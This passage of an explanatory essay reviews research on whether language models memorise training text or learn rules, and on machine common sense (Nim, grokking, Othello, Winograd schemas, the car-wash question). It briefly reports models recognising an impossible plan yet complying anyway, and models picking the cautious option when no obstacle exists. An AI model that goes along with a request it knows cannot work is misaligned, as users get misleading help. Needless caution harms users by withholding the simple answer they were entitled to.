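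Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this starting position and on versions with six and seven heaps. They checked how often its network could tell a winning position from a losing one. It was right 90 per cent of the time with five heaps, a little over 60 per cent with six, and close to 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than chance. From the seven-heap starting position, the program failed to settle on any of the three winning moves even after looking at more than four million continuations.

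The network also had blind spots on the small board. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave taking eight, which loses, a probability of 97.4 per cent, and examining four million continuations did not correct the error. Yet it played the five-heap opening perfectly. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who can win from the usual start, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. A champion may win by steering the game towards positions it knows.

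They blame parity, the need to tell odd from even. Someone who can see most of a chess board can usually make a fair guess at who is winning, but in Nim one hidden heap can leave no clue, because the answer depends on every heap. A network that learns by gradually improving its guesses therefore has nothing to start from. Many of the results it learns from early in training are also misleading, because both sides are playing badly.

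Two further tests support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table and kept everything else the same. On five heaps, the table picked the right move about twice as often as the network. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removed the need for parity. The network then learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

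The lookup table's success is a problem for the argument from compression. Nim has a rule far shorter than any table of its positions, so a learner that looked for the shortest description should have found it. This network did not find it, and storing positions one by one worked better. Training may not find a short rule even when one exists.

But Zhou and Riis used a small network of an older type, searched only 50 to 100 continuations per move in training, and left newer designs for later work. They do not claim to have shown that self-play can never master Nim. When the study appeared in a journal in March 2026, Riis told Queen Mary University of London, in *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, that impressive performance "is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

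Riis has since found that a small change in the input can make a large difference. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024, since revised), he trained networks on a million examples of good replies in games with 20 heaps. A network given only the current position did badly, but one also given the previous position learned the replies, because it could detect what the opponent had just changed and restore the balance. This works only if the previous position was already balanced, and Riis supplied the correct replies. He leaves open whether a program could discover them by playing against itself.

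## Do models store examples or learn rules?

A large language model might store examples, like Zhou and Riis's lookup table for Nim, or it might have learned rules. To find out, researchers have prompted models to reproduce their training text, measured how much information the weights can store, examined how small networks work internally, and changed tasks so that a model should fail if it has only memorized examples.

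### Reciting the training text

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, did this with GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on an 825-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. They counted a passage as memorised if the model produced its next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. Recall increased with:

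- Size. A model with ten times as many weights recited 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Repetition. Models rarely recited passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but became far more likely to do so as the number of copies rose into the hundreds.
- Prompt length. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, recited 33 per cent of the passages with 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent with 450.

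These percentages are high because the researchers picked many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile as a whole. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions estimates from 0.1 to 10 per cent for various models and methods.

A model can easily continue some text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, without having seen it. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different web pages. It completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

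Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of check into a formal test. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated after it. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it got 7.54 per cent of the older passages exactly right, and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

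Their results for books were more dramatic. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, assigned to 50-token stretches of a book it had trained on and of a newer book by the same author. After the researchers removed the newer book's quotations from older works, stretches covering 68.5 per cent of the text of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything in the newer book. The figure for *The Hunger Games* was 53.3 per cent. *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, showed practically no sign of memorisation.

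But the model would never produce most of those stretches in practice. Some had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand attempts a second, one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. With up to 100,000 attempts per stretch, the model could still reliably reproduce 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. An earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), reports that some books were so thoroughly memorised that its researchers could reconstruct one from a single opening prompt.

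In ordinary use, recitation is much rarer. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech searched the complete training data of three open models for matches with the models' output. When prompted with an everyday sentence, the models repeated 50 or more consecutive tokens of training text in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, compared with 9 to 14 per cent when prompted with the opening of a training document. The rate was highest for OLMo 3 32B with no prompt, when 41 per cent of its outputs contained such a stretch, most of them coding exercises and other code. All three models had only been pre-trained, so the rates may differ for finished assistants.

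### How much the weights could hold

Models store some of the text they are trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can store by training small networks on data with no patterns to learn. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 symbols, so recording it takes 11 bits. If a trained network's predictions make it possible to record each token in only 3 bits, the other 8 must be stored in its weights. As the amount of training data increased, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

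That makes it possible to estimate how much of its training text a real model could keep. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- The weights could hold 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- If general knowledge of language reduced the text to 3 bits per token, which is a generous assumption, the training data would still contain 45 trillion bits.
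- The weights could therefore hold about 0.064 per cent of the text, or one token in every 1,560.

Even this assumes that the model used its weights for nothing else. OLMo 3 32B has four times as many weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so its share would be ten times higher, but still under 1 per cent.

The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain because it comes from networks with at most 20 million weights, and other methods give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 in its own experiments. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a weight can't hold more than that, and even the full 16 bits would bring Llama's share to only 0.28 per cent.

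The estimate is also consistent with the finding that a model had memorised 1 per cent of the Pile. One per cent of 825 gigabytes is about 8 billion characters, which good prediction can compress to roughly 8 billion bits. By this estimate, a model with 6 billion weights could hold about 22 billion bits. It also needs to store a repeated passage only once.

So a model can't contain a full copy of its training text. It could still store the facts without their wording, since thousands of pages that mention the capital of France all repeat one short fact. The calculation also doesn't show whether the model has learned rules or many rough associations.

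Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on real text, after removing duplicates. The networks memorised passages until their capacity was nearly full, and only then did their predictions of new text begin to improve, possibly because a network without room to store each example separately has to keep what the examples have in common. With enough data, the networks completed passages from the training set no more often than new ones. Cooper and colleagues object to the wider conclusion, drawn by some people, that a model's reciting a text is poor evidence that it memorised it. The test is whether a model does better on training text than on comparable new text, and Llama did so by a huge margin on some books.

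### A rule found inside a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 entries in the complete addition table, and it eventually filled in the rest almost perfectly. It could not have done this just by storing the training entries.

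They then worked out how. The network had learned to add by rotating around circles. To add *a* and *b*, it went through these steps:

1. It turned each number into a position on a circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It did this for five values of *k*, which set how far round the circle each successive number is.
2. It combined the two positions using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
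3. It scored every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), added up over the five circles.

Each cosine is 1 when *c* is correct. The network, which had not been given any trigonometry, used five values of *k*. With equal weight on each circle, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. When the researchers removed those five frequencies from the network's calculation, its answers became much less accurate, but removing the other frequencies did no such damage.

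The network had begun by memorising the training entries, and after about 1,400 passes through them it got nearly all of them right but did badly on the rest. The circular method then developed gradually while test results stayed poor. Those results improved sharply only when the network lost the memorised answers, between roughly 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Researchers at OpenAI had described this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and named it grokking. The training penalised large weights, and one rule probably incurred a smaller penalty than thousands of separate answers.

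This is one of the clearest known cases of a network learning a rule. But the task has a single exact rule, and the network was trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times. Nobody has analyzed a large model's everyday reasoning as completely.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or any indication that a board existed. Only 0.01 per cent of its predicted next moves were illegal.

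To check whether the model was relying on games it had seen, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether the network represented the board by training a second, much smaller network to read the colour of each square from the first one's internal activity. The second network was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when the first network had not been trained. To test whether the first network used this information, they altered its activity as though one disc had changed colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board.

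However, a network can give valid answers without having learned an accurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street plan that best fitted their answers contained impossible roads and flyovers. When the researchers forced a few detours, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

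Training data may explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues trained on championship games instead of random ones, over 5 per cent of the network's moves were illegal. There were far fewer championship games, and strong players also reach only a small part of the possible positions. A network trained only on sensible play has fewer examples of how the rules apply in unusual situations, and the same may be true of one trained only on sensible routes.

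### A city that no document named

Large models can also combine facts from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short documents that each gave the distance between a known city and "City 50337". One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which point is correct. No document gave the unknown city's real name. After training, a model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about what people eat there, without any of the documents in its context.

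In other tests, models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them, and models trained on the results of single coin tosses could identify which coins were biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in the weaker model and with more complicated patterns. The results still contradict the strict claim that models only retrieve stored text, because none of the training documents contained the answers. However, the model in the geography test needed stored knowledge of geography to find its answer.

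Yet models can fail at what looks like a much easier inference, reversing a fact they have learned. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Asked for the name that matched a description, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, but only about 0.1 per cent of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but given the parent it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent.

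The models could answer in either direction when the prompt contained the sentence about Hawthorne, so the failure lay in how training had stored the fact. Training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, and nothing in it directly teaches the reverse. City 50337 was different because many documents pointed to the same hidden fact, so representing the city as Paris helped the model predict all of them.

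In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta showed that also training models on reversed copies of the text largely removed the problem. A current model can also list possible celebrities while reasoning and check each one's parents. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often current systems will fail at such questions, but they show that a model can store a fact without being able to use it in every inference that depends on it.

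### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to follow it when one detail changes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested this with 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so that 27 + 62 = 100. Others used a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0 or a chess set with the knights and bishops swapped. The paper also included simple questions to check that the models understood each change.

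GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and did much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which appear more often in text because programmers use them. GPT-4 and the other models generally still scored above chance on the altered tasks, so they seem to have learned something more general than the usual answers but less general than the rule. All of these models date from 2023 or before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on disguised planning puzzles suggest that later models do much better when a problem's surface details change.

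Chess lets researchers vary familiarity in finer steps. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions came from openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. For the least familiar, the researchers placed the two kings and up to 20 other pieces at random. They gave the models each position as a line of text and asked for the best move. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves.

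| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Illegal moves rose from 0.2 to 51.6 per cent for Gemini and from 2.2 to 72.0 per cent for Claude, although many of Claude's failures with scattered pieces were answers that ran out of space.

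Pleiss and colleagues treat the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. This evidence is persuasive about models that answer at once. A model that plays legally in known openings but illegally in most strange positions either hasn't fully learned the rules or can't apply them without working through them.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the scattered positions, but in only 0.4 per cent of the openings. A player in check must get out of it, so most otherwise legal moves become illegal. In the scattered positions, 21.9 per cent of GPT-5's moves were illegal when the player was in check, compared with 0.9 per cent when the player was not. GPT-5 had trouble with the rule about check, which almost never applied in the openings.

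GPT-5 had more trouble playing well than playing legally. Its legal moves in the scattered positions lost the equivalent of nearly two pawns on average, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in the openings. Reasoning reduced losses by 77 per cent in the openings and 65 per cent in the scattered positions, so Pleiss and colleagues suspect that it mainly helps models exploit what they have memorised. That seems too strong, because the 65 per cent reduction came in positions chosen to make memory useless. The researchers also tested no people on these positions, and strong human players lose much of their advantage when familiar patterns disappear. But a specialised program that had learned through self-play lost only about half a pawn per move in its worst category, so a system that learns can handle strange positions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since these tests.

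### When the test was in the training data

To interpret a model's high test score, researchers need to know what was in its training data. The data are contaminated if they contain test questions or close copies of them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and, for 13.8 per cent of them, found substantial parts of the wording along with the correct answer.

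They also had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to refer to people and things indirectly, then gave both versions to six models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each scored 14.6 percentage points lower on the reworded questions, while GPT-4o's score did not fall. This suggests that familiar wording helps some models, but the results call for caution. The study gives the average loss as 7.0 points in one place and 11.5 in another, and DeepSeek-R1's score of 29 per cent on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four answers, looks like a scoring error. The rewording may also have made some questions harder or less clear.

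In a further test, the models had to fill in a word missing from a question, and on average they got it right 47 per cent of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with picking a word at random, which would almost never succeed. But people can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A fair comparison would use new questions of the same kind, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Without that comparison, the results don't support the study's conclusion that models have memorised most of the questions.

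Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models for programming for signs of memorisation, using 19 sets of test problems. They made small but progressively larger changes to each problem and recorded the largest sudden drop in answer quality. A sudden drop after a slight change would suggest memorisation, because the answers of a model that understood the problem should get worse gradually.

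The highest scores on this measure, up to 0.8, included StarCoder's on a set of problems named APPS. StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data, so the measure did detect a known case. Qwen's programming model mostly scored below 0.4. Surprisingly, scores were low on two test sets widely suspected of having leaked into training data. Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, scored 0.2 to 0.4, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, scored below 0.1.

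Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this material. That is possible, but a model that does badly on the original problem has little room to get worse when the problem changes. Conversely, they acknowledge that a sharp drop may come from a gap in the model's knowledge rather than from memorisation. The models they describe have 13 to 16 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

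### Why one model can do both

The addition table was ideal for testing whether a network had stored examples or learned a rule, because Nanda and colleagues knew exactly which entries the network had seen and could look inside it to see how it worked out the others. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data or weights, so they have to rely on new questions and altered rules, but the model may have been trained on similar ones.

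There are many possibilities between copying a passage and applying a general rule. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes evidence that models piece together memories from many similar but not identical passages. This is closer to Kambhampati's approximate retrieval than to either extreme. A model can also learn a rule that covers most cases but misses an awkward one, as GPT-5 seems to have done with check.

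Training strengthens whatever improves a model's predictions, and predicting ordinary text takes both stored facts and rules. In the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815, so in 1843 she turned 28", no rule gives the year of her birth, so a model has to store it. It could store the 28 as well, but a model that can subtract doesn't need to, and subtraction also helps with millions of other sentences. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that some memorisation is necessary for the best results, because many of the examples a learner meets are rare and follow no pattern it could have learned elsewhere.

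Repetition affects how much a model relies on stored examples rather than rules. If a licence notice appears thousands of times, storing its exact wording helps each time, whereas a particular sum may never come up again. A model can also hold both stored examples and rules in the same weights. For thousands of training passes, Nanda's network held both its memorised answers and the developing rule. This change did not show in its score on the training entries, which stayed perfect throughout.

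## How far do machines show common sense?

Nanda's network needed only one rule, which applied to every sum. Everyday life involves many facts and rules, and a person with common sense picks out the few that matter. Researchers first tried to supply the facts and rules by hand.

### Common sense typed in by hand

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984. An encyclopedia leaves out what its readers already know, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat wanted his staff to write all of this down, one assertion at a time, in a formal language based on logic. Some assertions contradict each other, so the staff sorted them into contexts. Vampires don't exist in everyday life, for example, but they do in *Dracula*.

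A program then chained the assertions together. In one of Lenat's demonstrations, a search of a picture library for a happy person turned up a photograph whose caption described a man watching his daughter take her first steps. The caption didn't mention happiness, but Cyc inferred it from assertions that parents love their children, that first steps are an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. By McCarthy's definition, Cyc therefore had some common sense.

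In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it had not reached that point when he died in 2023.

Cyc could make mistakes even when its assertions were correct. It once processed a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc contained the assertion that people have no electrical parts, but it counted the razor as part of "Fred while shaving", so it asked whether Fred was still a person.

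### What a reader adds to a story

In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2019) give an example from a children's book. A boy named Almanzo finds a wallet in the street and asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with $1,500 in it.

Readers of the book can work out without being told why Mr Thompson slapped his pocket, because they know that people often keep wallets in their pockets, can drop things without noticing, urgently check when something important may be missing, and can often feel an object through cloth. Small changes to the story would call for different knowledge. Mr Thompson would not have panicked if Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, and he would probably have known already that his wallet was gone if a robber had taken it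 at knifepoint. In November 2018 Marcus and Davis tried the story on a leading program of the time, which wrongly answered that Mr Thompson had found the wallet.

One could add all this to Cyc, but understanding the next story would take different knowledge. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a book review, illustrates the problem with a coffee mug. The reviewer knows that his mug would break if it fell from the window but not if it fell on the carpet, that it would make a poor birthday present for his wife, and that it took no part in the French Revolution. He had never thought of most of these facts before writing the review. When a draught blows through the room, all that matters is that the mug can hold down paper. He argues that common sense is mainly the ability to see what is relevant. McCarthy had run into the same difficulty when he tried to get a program to pick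 a few premises from everything in its memory.

Language models learn from text, so researchers don't have to list common-sense facts by hand. But Marcus and Davis point out that skilled writers leave out what readers can fill in for themselves, so a model has to learn much of its common sense from text that rarely states it.

### How Winograd schemas fell

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether a program could fill in such gaps. It consists of pairs of sentences like these:

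- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The program has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy if "it" is too big and the suitcase if "it" is too small. Grammar allows either reading, so a reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. Because the sentences differ by one word, a program that always picks the trophy, or always picks the last noun, will get exactly half of them right. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published one in 1972.

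Programs did badly at first. A 2016 contest offered $25,000 for a score of 90 per cent, but the best entry scored 58 per cent. In 2019, GPT-2 reached about 71 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and later that year a language model with extra training on similar sentences passed 90 per cent.

Researchers soon found that models could answer some Winograd schemas without common sense. One describes a tree crashing through the roof of a house, followed by "now I have to get it repaired". People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word association is enough to link "it" to the roof. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues counted 37 sentences of this kind among the test's 273. Some models' training data also included schemas from the test. Brown and colleagues reported that 132 of the schemas were in GPT-3's training data, though in a different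 format, and that its score fell by only 2.6 points when they left out the overlapping examples.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring in 2021 to give credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Popular models that had not trained on similar problems then did no better than chance. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the test, reviewed its history with Vid Kocijan and others in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They concluded that the programs had passed the test without acquiring the common sense it was supposed to require.

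Programs also improved on harder tests. WinoGrande, from 2019, has 44,000 problems of the same type, and its makers used software to remove those that word association could solve. People scored 94 per cent and the best program of the time scored 79. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5. In HellaSwag, also from 2019, a system picks the most likely continuation of a short description. *BrainBench* (2026), a newer test of common sense, describes HellaSwag's endings as "adversarially filtered", meaning that HellaSwag's makers kept wrong endings that fooled the models of the day. Those models scored below 50 per cent and people above 95, but by 2023 GPT-4 had caught up with people.

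Catching up with people on HellaSwag may not show common sense. In 2025 Pavel Chizhov and colleagues gave models the test's possible endings without the descriptions that came before them. More than 65 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. In those cases the models were probably picking the ending that sounded most natural.

### Everyday trick questions

SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test from 2024, is designed so that the natural-sounding answer is wrong. In one published question, somebody puts ice cubes in a frying pan minute by minute while an egg fries, and the question asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because ice melts in a hot pan, but the details can lead the reader to calculate how many cubes went in during that minute instead.

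According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. Each model answers every question five times. The instructions tell the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which may steer it away from the arithmetic.

Top scores on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, have roughly doubled in two years. An early copy of SimpleBench's page lists 41.7 per cent for o1-preview in 2024 and 76.4 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the leader in late 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives 81.9 for Claude Fable, released in June 2026, against 83.7 for people. At least one model may since have outscored people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists 86.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra on 8 September, but Tabbit says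 it could not recheck the original source.

The evidence on whether these models have overtaken people comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all. Chance alone would make their average uncertain by about five points either way, and nine other people might have been better or worse at such questions. So the leading models are about level with the people tested. Because people miss one question in six on this test, machines could also match the average and still make mistakes that almost no person would.

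### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question of this kind spread across social media. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each model was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed. The right answer is "drive", because the car has to be there. Asked once, 11 of the 53 models said "drive". Asked ten more times each, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time. The wrong answers mostly said walking was quicker, cheaper and greener. Perplexity's Sonar said "drive" the first time, on the bizarre grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten later runs it gave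 the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

Opper also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Of the 53 models, 46 did worse than that, and GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well. But people answered by pressing one of two buttons, and many may have paid little attention. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and the rest pressed a button at random, then 57 per cent did not read it properly. Someone with a real dirty car to wash would surely do better. Still, over a quarter of the people answered wrongly, so it is hard to argue that a single wrong answer proves a complete lack of common sense.

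More reasoning often helps, but not reliably. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with its reasoning mode on and never with it off. Kimi K2 Thinking, which also reasons before answering, was right only twice. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. The model was never right without instructions, but it was right 85 per cent of the time when told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in turn. Describing the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30 per cent. Working out the purpose of the trip seems to have mattered more than having further facts.

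That remedy worked much less well within a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly in all 100 trials when given only the four-part instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind a commercial product uses, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

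Small changes in wording may matter too. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* asked six models whether to walk or "take my car", and all six picked the car. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll with the original wording, got the answer "walk" from 36 of 49 models. The phrase "take my car" draws attention to the car, which may explain some of the difference, but the six models included several of the strongest, so the wording may not explain all of it.

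Newer models don't always do better than older ones. Claude Opus improved from never being right in version 4.5 to always being right in version 4.6. But GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

One famous question is little evidence about common sense in general. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, therefore built a set of 1,145 requests based on plans that cannot work, each with numbers that might lead a model to start calculating. The plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not proceed as if the plan were possible.

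Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 45.5 per cent and MiniMax-M2.7's only 8.8 per cent. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers. Newer versions from Anthropic and OpenAI beat older ones by 10 and 4 points respectively, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the older DeepSeek-R1.

These figures don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tested draft questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and reworded the natural-sounding ones it passed so that the problem was harder to spot. They didn't test the finished questions on people, so it is unknown how many people would start calculating. Strict marking also lowers the models' scores. In 21.7 per cent of its answers, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway, which may reflect training to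 be helpful more than a lack of everyday knowledge.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. More than 90 per cent of the answers were right. This is good evidence for those cases, but it doesn't show that the models also knew the relevant fact when they had never noticed a problem, because the researchers didn't include such cases in this test.

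If the conclusion holds more widely, it narrows the common-sense claim. A model that knows water runs through a slotted spoon, yet plans how many trips to make with one, lacks reliable judgement about when the fact matters. The coffee-mug example was about this ability. The model doesn't need another assertion of the kind Lenat's staff wrote, but for a user who wants the job done, the result is the same as if it didn't know the fact.

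In a further experiment with two of the models, a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible raised the scores substantially. A developer could add this instruction to every conversation, so users wouldn't have to foresee the trap. These requests can't show whether the instruction improves a model's judgement or just makes it more suspicious, because they all contain a trap.

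### What a right answer shows

When asked about a trip to the car wash, a model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car has to be there, or because it has learned that "drive" is the safe answer to such questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tell these apart by changing the purpose of the trip. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car and should walk, so a model that always answers "drive" will get this wrong.

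They built 100 pairs of everyday choices on this principle. In each pair an unstated obstacle rules out the easy option in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. In one pair the edit turns a couch into a lamp. At least four out of five human raters had to agree on the right choice in every version. If *p*₁ is how often a model picks the cautious option when the obstacle is there, and *p*₂ is how often it picks that option when the obstacle is gone, its selectivity is

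*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always picks the cautious option scores 0, although it would score 100 per cent on a test of only traps.

| | Cautious option, obstacle present | Cautious option, obstacle removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
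| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that always passed the car-wash test, also spotted every obstacle in this test. But in nearly a fifth of the cases without an obstacle, it acted as if there were one. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters. The comparison slightly favours people because the researchers kept only the items on which the raters agreed.

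Li and colleagues also tested whether the feasibility of an option really decides a model's answer. For seven open models they calculated

*s* = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

so that a positive number favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model grasped that the car must be there, *s* should stay negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, only lower. Six of the models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

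The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" even at short distances, although its curve was not flat. For coffee 10 metres away its *s* was only 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Making the destination a car wash lowered *s* by about 2.5 on average, which would leave it near −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. The need for the car was one consideration among others, and here it was enough to outweigh the short distance. This finding comes from fairly small open models that had to answer at once, so it may not apply to a leading model that reasons first.

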